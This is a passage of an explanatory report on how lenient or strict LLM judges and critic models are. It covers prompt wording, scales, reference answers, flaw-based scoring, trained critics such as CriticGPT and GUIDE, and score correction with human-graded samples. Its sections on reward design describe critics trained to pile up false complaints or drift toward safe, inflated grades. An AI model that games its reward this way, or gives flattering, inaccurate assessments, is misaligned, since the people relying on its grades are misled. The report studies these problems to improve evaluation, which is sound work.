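The prompt's tone made little difference to most models. The exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was 0.54 points lenient with a neutral prompt and became stricter with both very rude and very polite ones. Its agreement with human scores rose from 0.43 to 0.48 with either tone, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Across the seven models in the main analysis, all initially lenient, agreement tended to rise when the shift brought a model's average closer to the human average and to fall when it did not. Zhang and Li therefore attribute DeepSeek's gain to greater strictness rather than better judgement.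 The same shift would have lowered its agreement if the human graders had been more generous.

The overall quality of the search rankings hardly changed, although individual passages swapped places. In the least stable case, changing the tone reversed the order of about one pair in eight, ignoring ties. The rude prompts also discouraged explanations, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rudeness. Small differences in wording can matter more than tone. One of three equally polite prompts lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement from 0.45 to 0.27, while the other two did not lower it.

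Longer instructions can make a judge stricter too. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 combinations of model, prompt and scale on questions with known answers. The "leniency rate" was 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with a long one, and the effect had the same direction in nine of ten models. Accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 98.3%, so the rate probably describes which way the few errors went. But Thelwall and colleagues found that a longer prompt raised the scores of grant proposals, so what the added text asks for presumably matters more than its length.

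Even a completely different prompt may leave the ranking mostly intact. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had two open-weight OpenAI models score solutions to research-level maths problems with three different prompts, averaging 64 grading attempts for each solution. The prompts produced different score levels, but the rankings correlated above 0.9. Averaging reduces random variation, so rankings based on single scores would probably agree less.

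### Scales and labels

Changing the grading scale can change the percentage a model gives for the same judgement. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade its own answers on thirteen numerical scales and converted the results to percentages. On a set of difficult user requests, the average was 97.4% on a 0 to 5 scale and 93.3% on both the 0 to 10 and 0 to 100 scales. The study did not test third-party work. It also had no human scores for comparison, so the lower figure is not necessarily more accurate.

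GPT-5-mini gave full marks in 78.9% of its evaluations on the 0-to-5 scale. On an unusual scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, only 80% of the way up the range, apparently because it chose a round number over the maximum. A critic can therefore look strict because of where the numbers it gives most often fall on the scale.

Kim and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the model that a fully correct or excellent answer earns the maximum. On maths problems, the share of scores on the odd scale that were more than ten percentage points away from the 0-to-5 results fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On the difficult user requests, where quality is more a matter of opinion, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. The instruction makes scores more consistent between scales by making full marks more common, so it does not reduce leniency.

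In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items on three scales. The table reports agreement as an intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if two sets of scores match in level and spread as well as ranking. It gives the average gap as a percentage of the scale.

| Scale | Agreement between models and people | Average gap |
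| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The advantage of the 0-to-5 scale is small and did not hold for every kind of task. Human and model scores agreed best on the 0-to-10 scale for open-ended conversation and on the 0-to-100 scale for sentence similarity, though each task had only 25 items. The human raters may explain part of the dip in agreement on the 0-to-10 scale. The six men agreed with one another noticeably less on that scale than on the other two, and their agreement with the models fell more than the women's did. The gaps are absolute values, so they cannot show whether any scale made the models more lenient.

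Seemingly cosmetic changes to a prompt can alter individual scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* by Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o changed 24% of its scores on one collection of answers when the prompt listed the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of from 1 to 5. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed 18%. These figures count changes in either direction, so they are evidence that the scores are unstable, not that grading became harsher or more lenient. A critic whose scores will be compared with human scores should use the human graders' scale and wording, and keep them fixed.

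### Reference answers

In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found that, across three languages, judge models tended to accept incorrect answers when the prompt contained no reference answer. They first tested what the models knew about a task, then had them grade other answers with and without a reference, varying its position in the prompt. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though that was an extreme result. A comparison with a sample of human judgements generally supported the changes.

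*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts and found that scores given without a reference clustered near the top of the scale. The paper suggests that this may be partly because most answers look strong in isolation, and that showing a judge two answers together can help.

A reference answer, unlike a strict instruction, can improve a judge's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a judge's balanced accuracy on 500 pairs was 64.5% with neither a reference answer nor background information, 85.2% with the background information and 91.9% with the reference. The last figure is high partly because a correct answer in this test repeats the reference, so the judge only has to spot the match.

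References help less when good answers can differ. In the same study, a reference summary led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) shows the same weakness with factual questions. Judging 624 answers against references alone produced 5 lenient errors and 66 strict ones, mostly because the references were incomplete. On 26 correct answers that reference-based grading had marked incorrect, judges gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 when they had only the references, and 0.65 to 0.78 when they had retrieved facts instead.

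A reference can also contradict what the judge model learned in training. Dongryeol Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that the models' scores became unreliable. A similar conflict could arise when the correct answer has changed since a model's training.

Student code falls between these cases, since a task has a clear goal but many possible solutions. Removing the reference solution moved Gemini Flash-Lite's marks on Habibullah and colleagues' vision exam from 1.78 points too low to 3.30 points too high. But the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had been marking that exam far too low, and removing the solution cut its average error by 3.12 points. Qwen may have been penalising students whose solutions differed from the reference. Good funding proposals can vary even more, so including a reference proposal in the prompt could easily make a critic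 too strict towards other good ideas.

### Grades computed from flaws

A grader can ask a model to identify flaws instead of asking it for a number, and then use a fixed rule to convert those flaws into a grade. Liu and colleagues recommended this after their auditor labeled a flaw critical but still gave a middling score. The rule can't account for flaws the model misses, but it ensures that any serious flaw the model identifies lowers the score.

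*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* contains the most direct test. It compares rules for deciding which of a model's answers to trust, and checks whether a judge's systematic errors would push a comparison between two rules away from the human result. In 48 comparisons with answers scored on a five-point scale, DeepSeek's errors pushed away from the human result 29 times and MiniMax M3.1 Flash's did so 21 times. When the same models only chose an error category, which a fixed table converted into a score, this happened 4 times for each model. This is a large improvement, but it concerns answers to factual questions and the fairness of comparisons, not how leniently judges grade long documents.

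A grade computed from a list of criteria can still be lenient if the judge overlooks errors. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of weighted criteria for each answer. Some criteria added points for correct content, and others deducted points for specific errors. The score was the total as a percentage of the points available. One answer about the slang names of Iraqi banknotes earned none of the 37 available points and lost 26 for errors, for a score of −70%. Two of those errors were invented facts, with a deduction of 4 points each. A judge that overlooked both would give the answer −49%, more than 20 percentage points too high.

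This design is biased towards leniency because the experts wrote penalties only for errors they had found in that answer. A judge could therefore get a penalty wrong only by failing to apply it, whereas mistakes about the correct content could be too lenient or too harsh. Using the same list of possible flaws for every piece of work would avoid this bias, since a judge could also report a flaw that isn't there.

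Scoring each criterion in a separate call might stop a good impression on one criterion from raising the scores on the others, but there is less evidence on this method. Habibullah and colleagues graded each exam question in a separate call and did not compare this with grading a whole exam at once.

Grading several works in one prompt had mixed effects on GPT-5-mini's ratings of job applications and chief executives. The order of the works may also matter. In *Agents-as-Peers* by Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), twelve models graded one another's answers to 420 questions. The answer in the first position scored 0.39 points higher out of 10 when the order was fixed than when it was random. The fixed order always put the same model first, so the gap may partly reflect how judges treat that model's answers. Shuffling the order is easy and prevents any advantage from going to the same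 author every time.

### Choice of model

Switching models can change severity as much as rewording the prompt. Abdoli and colleagues compared five judge models with native speakers who had graded 302 answers about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. A model was lenient if it scored the answers higher than the speakers did.

| Judge | Average gap (percentage points) | Average size of error (percentage points) |
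| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −1.12 | 10.21 |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.01 | 13.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.32 | 10.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.10 | 11.35 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | +6.56 | 12.42 |

Four of the five models were lenient, but the average gap is a poor measure of grading quality. Grok was the second closest to neutral even though it made the largest errors, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. All five models made larger errors on cultural questions than on linguistic ones. Gemini and Grok did not grade answers from their own developers' models, so they graded only about 200 answers each, and their results are not strictly comparable with the others. A single expert graded each answer, and Abdoli and colleagues found that the Egyptian experts were more generous than the Iraqi ones. A different group of experts could therefore have made GPT-5.4 look lenient.

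Models also differ in how widely they spread their scores. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, two Qwen models gave most maths solutions a score close to 10, while OpenAI's open-weight models used the whole range. A stricter pass mark cannot separate solutions with the same score. Models disagree most on ambiguous items. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, changing only the model reversed an average of 36.5% of the verdicts on such items.

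Taking the median score from several models can reduce the effect of one unusually harsh or generous model. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, uses the median of three models from different developers for this reason. But the median won't correct errors that the models share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the median of three models never beat the most accurate single judge, and was up to 12.8 percentage points less accurate. The comparison somewhat favours the single judge, because the study picked the best one using the same data. Someone who doesn't know in advance which judge is best may still prefer the median.

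Every piece of work should go to the same model or panel. Margalit and colleagues found that their twelve judges differed markedly in severity, but adjusting for this moved no model by more than two places in the ranking. Each judge had graded nearly all the same answers, so a harsh judge lowered every model's score. If half of a funder's proposals went to a harsh model and half to a generous one, the difference in severity would determine who got the money.

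### A prompt for grading a proposal

The prompt below puts the better-supported methods together for a funder that wants a score from 0 to 5.

> You are a strict but fair reviewer. Someone I do not know wrote the proposal below, and I need an accurate assessment of it. Assess the research question, method, team, budget and expected benefit separately, using only the funder's criteria, which follow. Do not mark a part down because you would have done it differently. For each part, first list any flaws and quote the passage that shows each one. If required information is missing, list that as a flaw. Then choose one category: "sound" if the part meets the criteria and has no flaw that would affect the project; "minor flaw" if the team could fix the flaw without changing the plan; "major flaw" if the results would be unreliable or much less useful unless the plan changed; or "fatal flaw" if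 the project could not achieve its aim. Do not give an overall score.

A spreadsheet then gives each part 1 point if it is sound, 0.7 for a minor flaw, 0.3 for a major flaw and 0 for a fatal one, and adds them up. Any fatal flaw caps the total at 1. A proposal with three sound parts, a minor flaw in the budget and a major flaw in the method gets 3 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 4.0. If the flaw in the method were fatal, the sum would be 3.7, capped at 1. This prevents the model from labelling a flaw fatal and still awarding a 3 because the rest reads well. The model can still label a fatal flaw minor, but a person can catch that more easily with the quoted passages.

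The opening line is close to the default that worked well for the strongest models on the two exams, and the second sentence makes clear that the user is not the author. The prompt doesn't include an example of a good proposal, because good proposals differ too much. It also doesn't tell the model to be harsh, because a funder can adjust the points more predictably than the model's severity. The 0.7, the 0.3 and the limit of 1 are invented, and a funder should choose its own values using past proposals with human scores.

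Nobody has tested this combination. A funder could start with a simple check modeled on *GPBam*, which also has its judges grade three control answers for each case: the official solution, the solution to a different case, and a repetition of the facts. The funder's controls could be a proposal that its experts rated highly, a good proposal written for an unrelated call, and a text that only restates the call for proposals. If the third text gets a 4, the prompt is not ready to use on real applications.

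## Training models to be stricter and more accurate critics

Prompting can lower a model's grades but rarely helps it tell good work from bad, while training might do both. Researchers have trained critic models to imitate human reviews, find planted flaws, and reach verdicts that can be checked against known answers. How much this helps depends on what the training rewards.

### Imitating human reviewers

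The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on real reviews. Given a paper, the model learns to predict a human review of it word by word, including the rating. Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) did this in *OpenReviewer* with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and about 79,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS. They kept only reviews whose writers reported being fairly confident. They also used the earliest available version of each paper, because later versions may already fix what the reviewers criticised.

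*GUIDE* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) combined imitation with a reward to train GUIDE-7B, a system that judges a research idea from its abstract, claimed contributions, method and experimental setup, without the results. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 evaluations written by DeepSeek-R1. The model then wrote 16 evaluations of each of 1,000 ICLR submissions, and a separate classifier converted each evaluation into a probability for every rating from 1 to 10. An evaluation earned a higher reward if these probabilities matched the human ratings and if its wording overlapped with the human reviews. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the best of the 16 evaluations and repeated the cycle.

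The two projects tested their critics on different papers, so the table compares each one with its own human reviewers.

| Project | Critic | Mean score | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenReviewer | Llama 3.1 8B before training | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| OpenReviewer | GPT-4o | 7.7 | 0.8 |
| OpenReviewer | OpenReviewer | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| OpenReviewer | Human reviewers | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| GUIDE | GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 0.32 |
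| GUIDE | QwQ-32B | 6.17 | 0.51 |
| GUIDE | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.04 | 0.44 |
| GUIDE | GUIDE-7B | 5.81 | 0.47 |
| GUIDE | Human reviewers | 5.13 | 1.21 |

GUIDE-7B was less lenient than the general models, but its mean score was still 0.68 points above the human reviewers' mean. Its scores varied far less than the human scores (a variance of 0.22 compared with 1.46) and about as much as the general models' scores. The comparison leaves out Qwen2.5-7B, so it doesn't show how much the training changed the mean score.

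OpenReviewer matched the human mean and nearly matched the spread. But a critic can match both without knowing which papers are good, and Idahl and Ahmadi do not report a correlation. Their error figures allow a rough estimate. OpenReviewer's scores were 0.96 points from the human averages, with a standard deviation of 0.85, which gives a mean squared error of 0.96² + 0.85² = 1.64. When a critic and the human reviewers have the same mean score,

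mean squared error = *s*² + *h*² − 2 × *r* × *s* × *h*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the critic's scores, *h* that of the human scores, and *r* the correlation between them. If the 1.2 in the table describes the papers' average human scores, *r* comes to about 0.38. A critic that gave every paper a 5.4 would have a mean squared error of 1.2² = 1.44, lower than OpenReviewer's. So the training removed the leniency, but OpenReviewer was still a fairly weak judge of individual papers.

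There is better evidence that GUIDE's training improved ranking. Liu, Meng and colleagues tested GUIDE-7B on 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2025, of which the conference had accepted 319. Among the 30% that GUIDE-7B rated highest, 51.3% had been accepted, compared with 50.2% for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. In a variant of the test, the figure rose from 43.0% for Qwen2.5-7B before training to 52.3% for GUIDE-7B.

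Accepting a fixed 30% of papers also makes leniency harmless, because no paper has to reach a pass mark. An existing review system that set its own pass mark accepted 85.4% of papers with DeepSeek-R1 and 17.1% with GPT-4.1-nano. Still, GUIDE-7B's accept-or-reject decisions were right for 69.1% of papers, only slightly more than the 68.1% that rejecting every paper would have gotten right.

Training a model to imitate reviewers is also limited in practice, because it requires reviews of rejected work, which few venues publish, and the model learns whatever standard the reviewers had at the time.

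### Rewarding the discovery of flaws

A critic that misses flaws could be trained on work with deliberately inserted flaws. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained OpenAI's CriticGPT this way. CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 generation, comments on code but doesn't grade it. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.

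The contractors, who knew where the bug was, then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings for ordinary preference training. Critics trained without the planted bugs were much worse. The researchers suspect this was because raters agreed less about critiques of unaltered code.

CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than they did. The two results are connected, since a critique with more claims is more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include a false one. To control the balance, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest

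reward-model score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus led to more bugs caught and more false complaints. "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" says the best balance is not known. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that did not exist.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, people checked the answer again, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, a second rater lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. About three quarters of its reports were wrong or concerned something less serious.

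An invented example shows how a reward can encourage false complaints. A critic is considering four complaints about a program, each with a different chance of being right. The table gives the average reward for making each one.

| Chance that the complaint is right | +1 if right, no penalty if wrong | +1 if right, −1 if wrong | +1 if right, −3 if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.60 |
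| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 |
| 5% | +0.05 | −0.90 | −2.80 |

If a critic earns one point for each correct complaint and loses nothing for a wrong one, even a complaint that is almost certainly wrong raises its expected reward, so training favours the longest possible list. If a wrong complaint loses *c* points, complaining raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds *c* / (1 + *c*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. A developer can therefore use the penalty to set how sure the critic should be before it complains. A low threshold makes sense for security flaws but probably not for comments on a student's essay.

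Penalising false complaints requires a way to recognise them, and a list of planted flaws isn't enough. Real code and papers have flaws that aren't on the list, and a critic scored against it would lose points for finding them. CriticGPT's human raters could give credit for such finds, but at considerable expense. The training material should also include plenty of sound work, since a critic trained almost entirely on faulty programs may learn to report faults by default.

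None of this sets a grade. As earlier experiments showed, a model can describe a serious flaw and still give a middling score.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

Many newer critics learn from verdicts that a program can check, so nobody has to rate each critique. In a common version, the critic is given a question and two answers, one of which the developers already know is better, and judges the pair several times. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. For example, if correct attempts earn 1 point, wrong ones earn 0, and five of eight are correct, the average is 0.625, so each correct attempt is 0.375 above average and each wrong one is 0.625 below. If all eight attempts get the same reward, the critic learns nothing from them.

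*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a judge trained only on groups with both right and wrong attempts. An attempt earns full credit if it picks the better answer, follows the required format and meets a condition on tool use. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) adds imitation. Its developers collect reasoning that led to correct verdicts, fine-tune the judge on it, and reward the verdict separately. According to *OpenReward* (2025), the developers of another judge, J1, extended the approach to prompts without a checkable answer by turning them into judging tasks with a checkable verdict.

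Rewards for choosing between two answers can improve ranking, but they do nothing about leniency. Suppose one answer deserves an 8 and the other a 3. A judge that scores them 8 and 3, 9 and 8, or 3 and 2 picks the right answer every time and earns the same reward. The standard formula for learning scores from such choices has the same gap:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

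Adding two points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so the training does not push scores toward any particular level. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) makes a related criticism of reward models that use this formula, arguing that their scores are meaningful only within a single prompt.

Rewarding a judge for its decisions to accept or reject single pieces of work does affect its leniency, but sometimes increases it. In the study of feedback on student programs described earlier, a judge that earned 1 point per correct verdict would average 0.924 by accepting everything, while the typical judge would average only 0.906. Training on that reward could therefore make the typical judge more lenient.

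Giving more points for a correct rejection reverses this. At 12 points for a correct rejection and 1 for a correct acceptance, accepting everything still averages 0.92 points, but the typical judge averages 1.11 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge in that study, averages 1.26. However, a judge then also scores higher on average by rejecting any comment with less than a 12/13 (92%) chance of being valid. A judge trained this way would reject many good comments, much as some code reviewers reject correct programs. A smaller weight, based on how much harm each kind of error does, would usually be better.

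### Rewarding accurate scores

Developers who want a critic's scores to have the right level and spread can reward it for coming close to the human score. A common reward is minus the squared error. Suppose a critic predicts that reviewers will disagree about a paper, with a 60% chance that the human score used in training will be a 3 and a 40% chance that it will be an 8.

| Grade | Average reward, minus squared error | Average reward, 1 point for an exact match |
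| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −10 | 0.6 |
| 5 | −6 | 0 |
| 8 | −15 | 0.4 |

Under the squared-error reward, the critic does best on average by giving a 5, which neither kind of reviewer would give. Its best choice is always the average of the scores it thinks possible, and when human scores are noisy, those averages lie close together. At a reliability of 0.3, which earlier seemed realistic for a single review, even a critic that knew every paper's true quality would earn the most by giving scores whose standard deviation was only √0.3, or 55%, of the reviewers'. Any doubt about the quality narrows the spread further.

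By the error formula from the OpenReviewer example, error is smallest when the spread of a critic's scores is *s* = *r* × *h*. For a critic that ranks papers as well as OpenReviewer seems to, this spread is 0.38 × 1.2, or about 0.46. GUIDE-7B's scores had a standard deviation of 0.47. The match may be a coincidence, since GUIDE's reward was not based on squared error, but it suggests that a critic with limited evidence should compress its scores somewhat if the only goal is a small error.

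GUIDE's reward had a different bias towards safe grades. It multiplied the predicted probability of each rating by the slightly smoothed share of human reviewers who gave that rating, then added up the results. The next table applies this rule, without the smoothing, to the paper that 60% of reviewers would give a 3 and 40% an 8. It also shows a logarithmic reward, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the critic gave to the actual human score.

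| Probability given to a 3 | Probability given to an 8 | Average reward, GUIDE's rule | Average reward, logarithmic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 0.60 | minus infinity |
| 90% | 10% | 0.58 | −0.98 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.52 | −0.67 |

GUIDE's rule gives the highest reward for putting all the probability on the likeliest rating, and Liu, Meng and colleagues say that they intended it to encourage such predictions. For a paper whose quality the system can't estimate, the likeliest rating is the most common one in the pool, usually in the middle. GUIDE's final ratings also include decimals such as 6.74, so the system probably averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, which would narrow the spread of ratings further.

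The logarithmic reward is highest on average when the critic's probabilities match how often reviewers give each rating, and this preserves the spread of the human ratings. If reviewers rate 10% of papers a 3, the critic's probability for a 3 will also average 10% across papers. Ordinary imitation training uses the same rule, because it maximises the logarithm of the probability of the human text, including the rating. That may be why OpenReviewer kept nearly all of the human spread.

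*Calibrated Decision Rewards* sets a similar goal for right-or-wrong answers. About 80% of the answers a judge scores at 0.8 should be correct, and this should remain true as training with the judge changes the model it grades. The paper cites evidence that current judges are badly overconfident when their scores come directly from next-word probabilities.

When someone needs a single grade, averaging the probabilities compresses the scale again, while drawing a grade at random from them restores the spread but leaves each grade partly to chance. A developer could also add a penalty whenever a batch of grades has a narrower spread than the human scores. At a correlation of 0.38, though, stretching the grades to the full human spread would raise the mean squared error from about 1.23 to 1.79. That increase shrinks only as the critic gets better at ranking. For most uses it seems wiser to train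 for ranking and calibrated probabilities, and to set the scale afterwards.

### What developers ask of their models

Preference training may reward generous grades, but developers ask for candour in their published rules. In the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to act as a "firm sounding board" instead of handing out praise when users want a critique of their work. The October 2025 version also forbids white lies. In one example, a user's haiku ignores the traditional syllable pattern. OpenAI rejects a reply that only praises the poem and approves one that also suggests an improvement and mentions the pattern, while adding that breaking it is fine.

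That rule covers the user's own work. A more general rule in the same document forbids misleading third parties as well as users. In another example, which is closer to third-party grading, a user quotes a definition of the electoral college and calls it "kind of bad". The approved reply calls the definition accurate and short, then lists what a fuller one could include. Simply agreeing with the user would have been too harsh.

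Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) goes further on honesty. It rules out white lies, "empty validation" and deliberately vague answers meant to placate people, and asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may choose what to emphasise out of compassion, but must not create a false impression. On a natural reading, Claude may comment gently on a failing essay but may not pass it. The document also asks Claude to express no more and no less confidence than it has, which is close to the honest probabilities discussed in the previous section.

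These rules address deliberate leniency. They offer little help when a model mistakes a weak paper for an average one or lacks information about what a score of 6 means at a given conference.

Published measurements of models' compliance with their specifications are too coarse to show whether the models give candid feedback. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models with 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Model Spec, an average of fewer than three per part. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times from 1 to 7 using a short rubric, and a reply counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur.

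The grader is itself a critic, and GPT-5 Thinking was one of the models it graded. The researchers checked the rubrics against human-labelled replies, which should catch gross leniency, though high compliance in general doesn't guarantee accurate grades. GPT-5 Thinking had the best result of the six models they compared, but GPT-5 scored ICLR papers 2.5 points higher than human reviewers did.

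## Correcting scores with a human-graded sample

A university that can't retrain a commercial model can still correct the model's marks. People mark a sample of the essays, called an anchor sample, and the university uses the differences between their marks and the model's to adjust the rest. This adjustment can correct marks that are too high on average or too close together, but it can't show which of two essays with the same model mark is better.

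### Adjusting numerical grades

Testing organisations have a similar problem when two versions of an exam differ in difficulty. Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, describes three ways to convert scores from one version to the other. All three can also convert a critic's scores to the scale of its human reference.

A mean offset subtracts the critic's average leniency from every score:

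corrected score = critic's score − (critic's mean − human mean)

Linear equating matches the spread of the human scores as well as their mean:

corrected score = human mean + (human standard deviation / critic's standard deviation) × (critic's score − critic's mean)

Equipercentile mapping matches the whole distribution. If 70% of a critic's scores are below 8, its 8 becomes the score that is higher than 70% of the human scores. Kolen illustrates this with two versions of a maths test taken by more than 3,000 students, where a 20 on one version corresponded to about a 17 on the other. The method usually needs a larger sample than the other two. With 100 anchor essays, the conversion for the top 5% depends on only five essays.

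The next table applies the offset and linear equating to five invented papers. The human scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.41, while the critic's have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The last column uses the least-squares line, which is the straight line with the smallest squared error. Its slope is the ratio of the two standard deviations multiplied by the correlation of 0.6, so it stretches the scores by 1.2, compared with 2 for linear equating.

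| Paper | Human | Critic | Mean offset | Linear equating | Least squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| B | 3 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.4 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.6 |
| E | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6.2 |
| Typical error (root mean square) | | 2.30 | 1.14 | 1.26 | 1.13 |

Linear equating suits a funder that wants the corrected scores to have the same spread as its reviewers' scores. It has a larger error than the simple offset because it stretches the critic's mistakes along with the real differences between papers. Least squares is better for someone who wants the smallest error on each paper. No method corrects the rank of paper C, which the humans placed first and the critic third.

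People and the critic must grade the same works, or at least comparable ones. If the human marks come from last year's essays and the critic's from this year's, a difference in means could reflect a difference between the classes. Kolen also limits the word "equating" to tests with the same content. Converting a critic's scores can't correct for it partly measuring something else, as it does when it gives grammar more weight than the human markers do.

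### A test on Brazilian essays

Sunkavalli tested these corrections on the twelve models that had marked the Brazilian practice essays. In each of 200 random splits, Sunkavalli calculated a correction from 100 essays and applied it to 400 others. The pass-mark columns show results for Amazon's Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheaper models, as shares of all essays. The pass mark is 600 out of 1,000.

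| Correction | Typical error, average of 12 models | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 191 points | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile mapping | 178 | 14% | 14% |

The offset reduced wrongful fails from 56% to 10% of essays but still left 26% on the wrong side of the pass mark. Sunkavalli concludes that none of these models should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted. In one set of English essays, the share that a trained rater passed but an uncorrected model failed ranged from 11% to 86% of the whole set, depending on the model. When a second trained rater took the model's place, the share was 4%.

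The errors are also large compared with the spread of the human marks, which had a standard deviation of about 180 points. Giving every essay the average human mark would produce a typical error of about 180 points. The uncorrected models did worse than that on average, and even the best correction did only about 14% better.

Sunkavalli attributes the poor result of equipercentile mapping to overfitting, meaning that the conversion followed chance features of the 100 essays. The error added by restoring the human spread could explain it just as well. The models' correlation with the human marks averaged 0.515. At that correlation, any correction that matches the human mean and spread has a typical error of 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)), or about 177 points. A least-squares line has an error of 180 × √(1 − 0.515²), or about 154. So the figure for "linear equating" looks like the result of a least-squares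 line, and a larger anchor sample would probably not have helped equipercentile mapping much. The 100 anchor essays were also too few to establish a difference as small as the one between the offset and the line.

An offset estimated from 10 essays reduced the typical error to 167 points, and 30 essays reduced it to 162. More essays help little because most of the remaining error is disagreement about individual essays. But the offset is still uncertain, because the disagreements have a standard deviation of about 159 points. Its standard error is therefore 159 / √10, or about 50 points, with 10 essays and 16 points with 100. An error in the offset moves every mark in the same direction, which could fail or pass many students near the pass mark.

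*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* measured how many human-graded essays it takes to detect any leniency or severity in a model's scoring. The median was 5 to 10 essays, depending on the collection. The highest figure was 1,460, for a model only 0.05 points too severe on a six-point scale, an error that hardly needs correcting. The lowest figures are optimistic because the test started at five essays, and intervals from so few tend to be too narrow. Each trait also needs its own offset. On one collection in the same study, Llama 3.1 70B scored cohesion 0.12 points too low and grammar 1.04 points too low.

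### Estimating the share of good work

For accept-or-reject verdicts, an anchor sample can show how much of a batch is good, though not which works the critic accepted by mistake. The share a critic accepts depends on the true share of good work and on the critic's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR), as described in the first section. Solving that equation for the true share gives

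true share = (share accepted + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for model judges.

Suppose that half of a batch is bad and that the critic accepts 96% of good work and rejects 25% of bad work, which are typical rates for the judges of student feedback. It then accepts 85.5% of the batch, the average of 96% and 75%. The formula gives the true share of good work: (0.855 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21 = 0.5.

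But dividing by 0.21 multiplies any error in the approval rate by almost five. If the critic accepts 86.5% of the batch instead of 85.5%, the estimate rises from 50% to 54.8%. Chance typically moves the approval rate by about one percentage point in a batch of 1,000. An error in the measured rates shifts the estimate further. If the true negative rate is 25% but was measured as 30%, the estimate becomes 59.6%.

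Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this formula with prediction-powered inference, which works like the mean offset. It takes the critic's approval rate for the whole batch and subtracts the average gap between critic and human verdicts in a labelled sample. A refined version gives the critic less weight when its verdicts are less informative:

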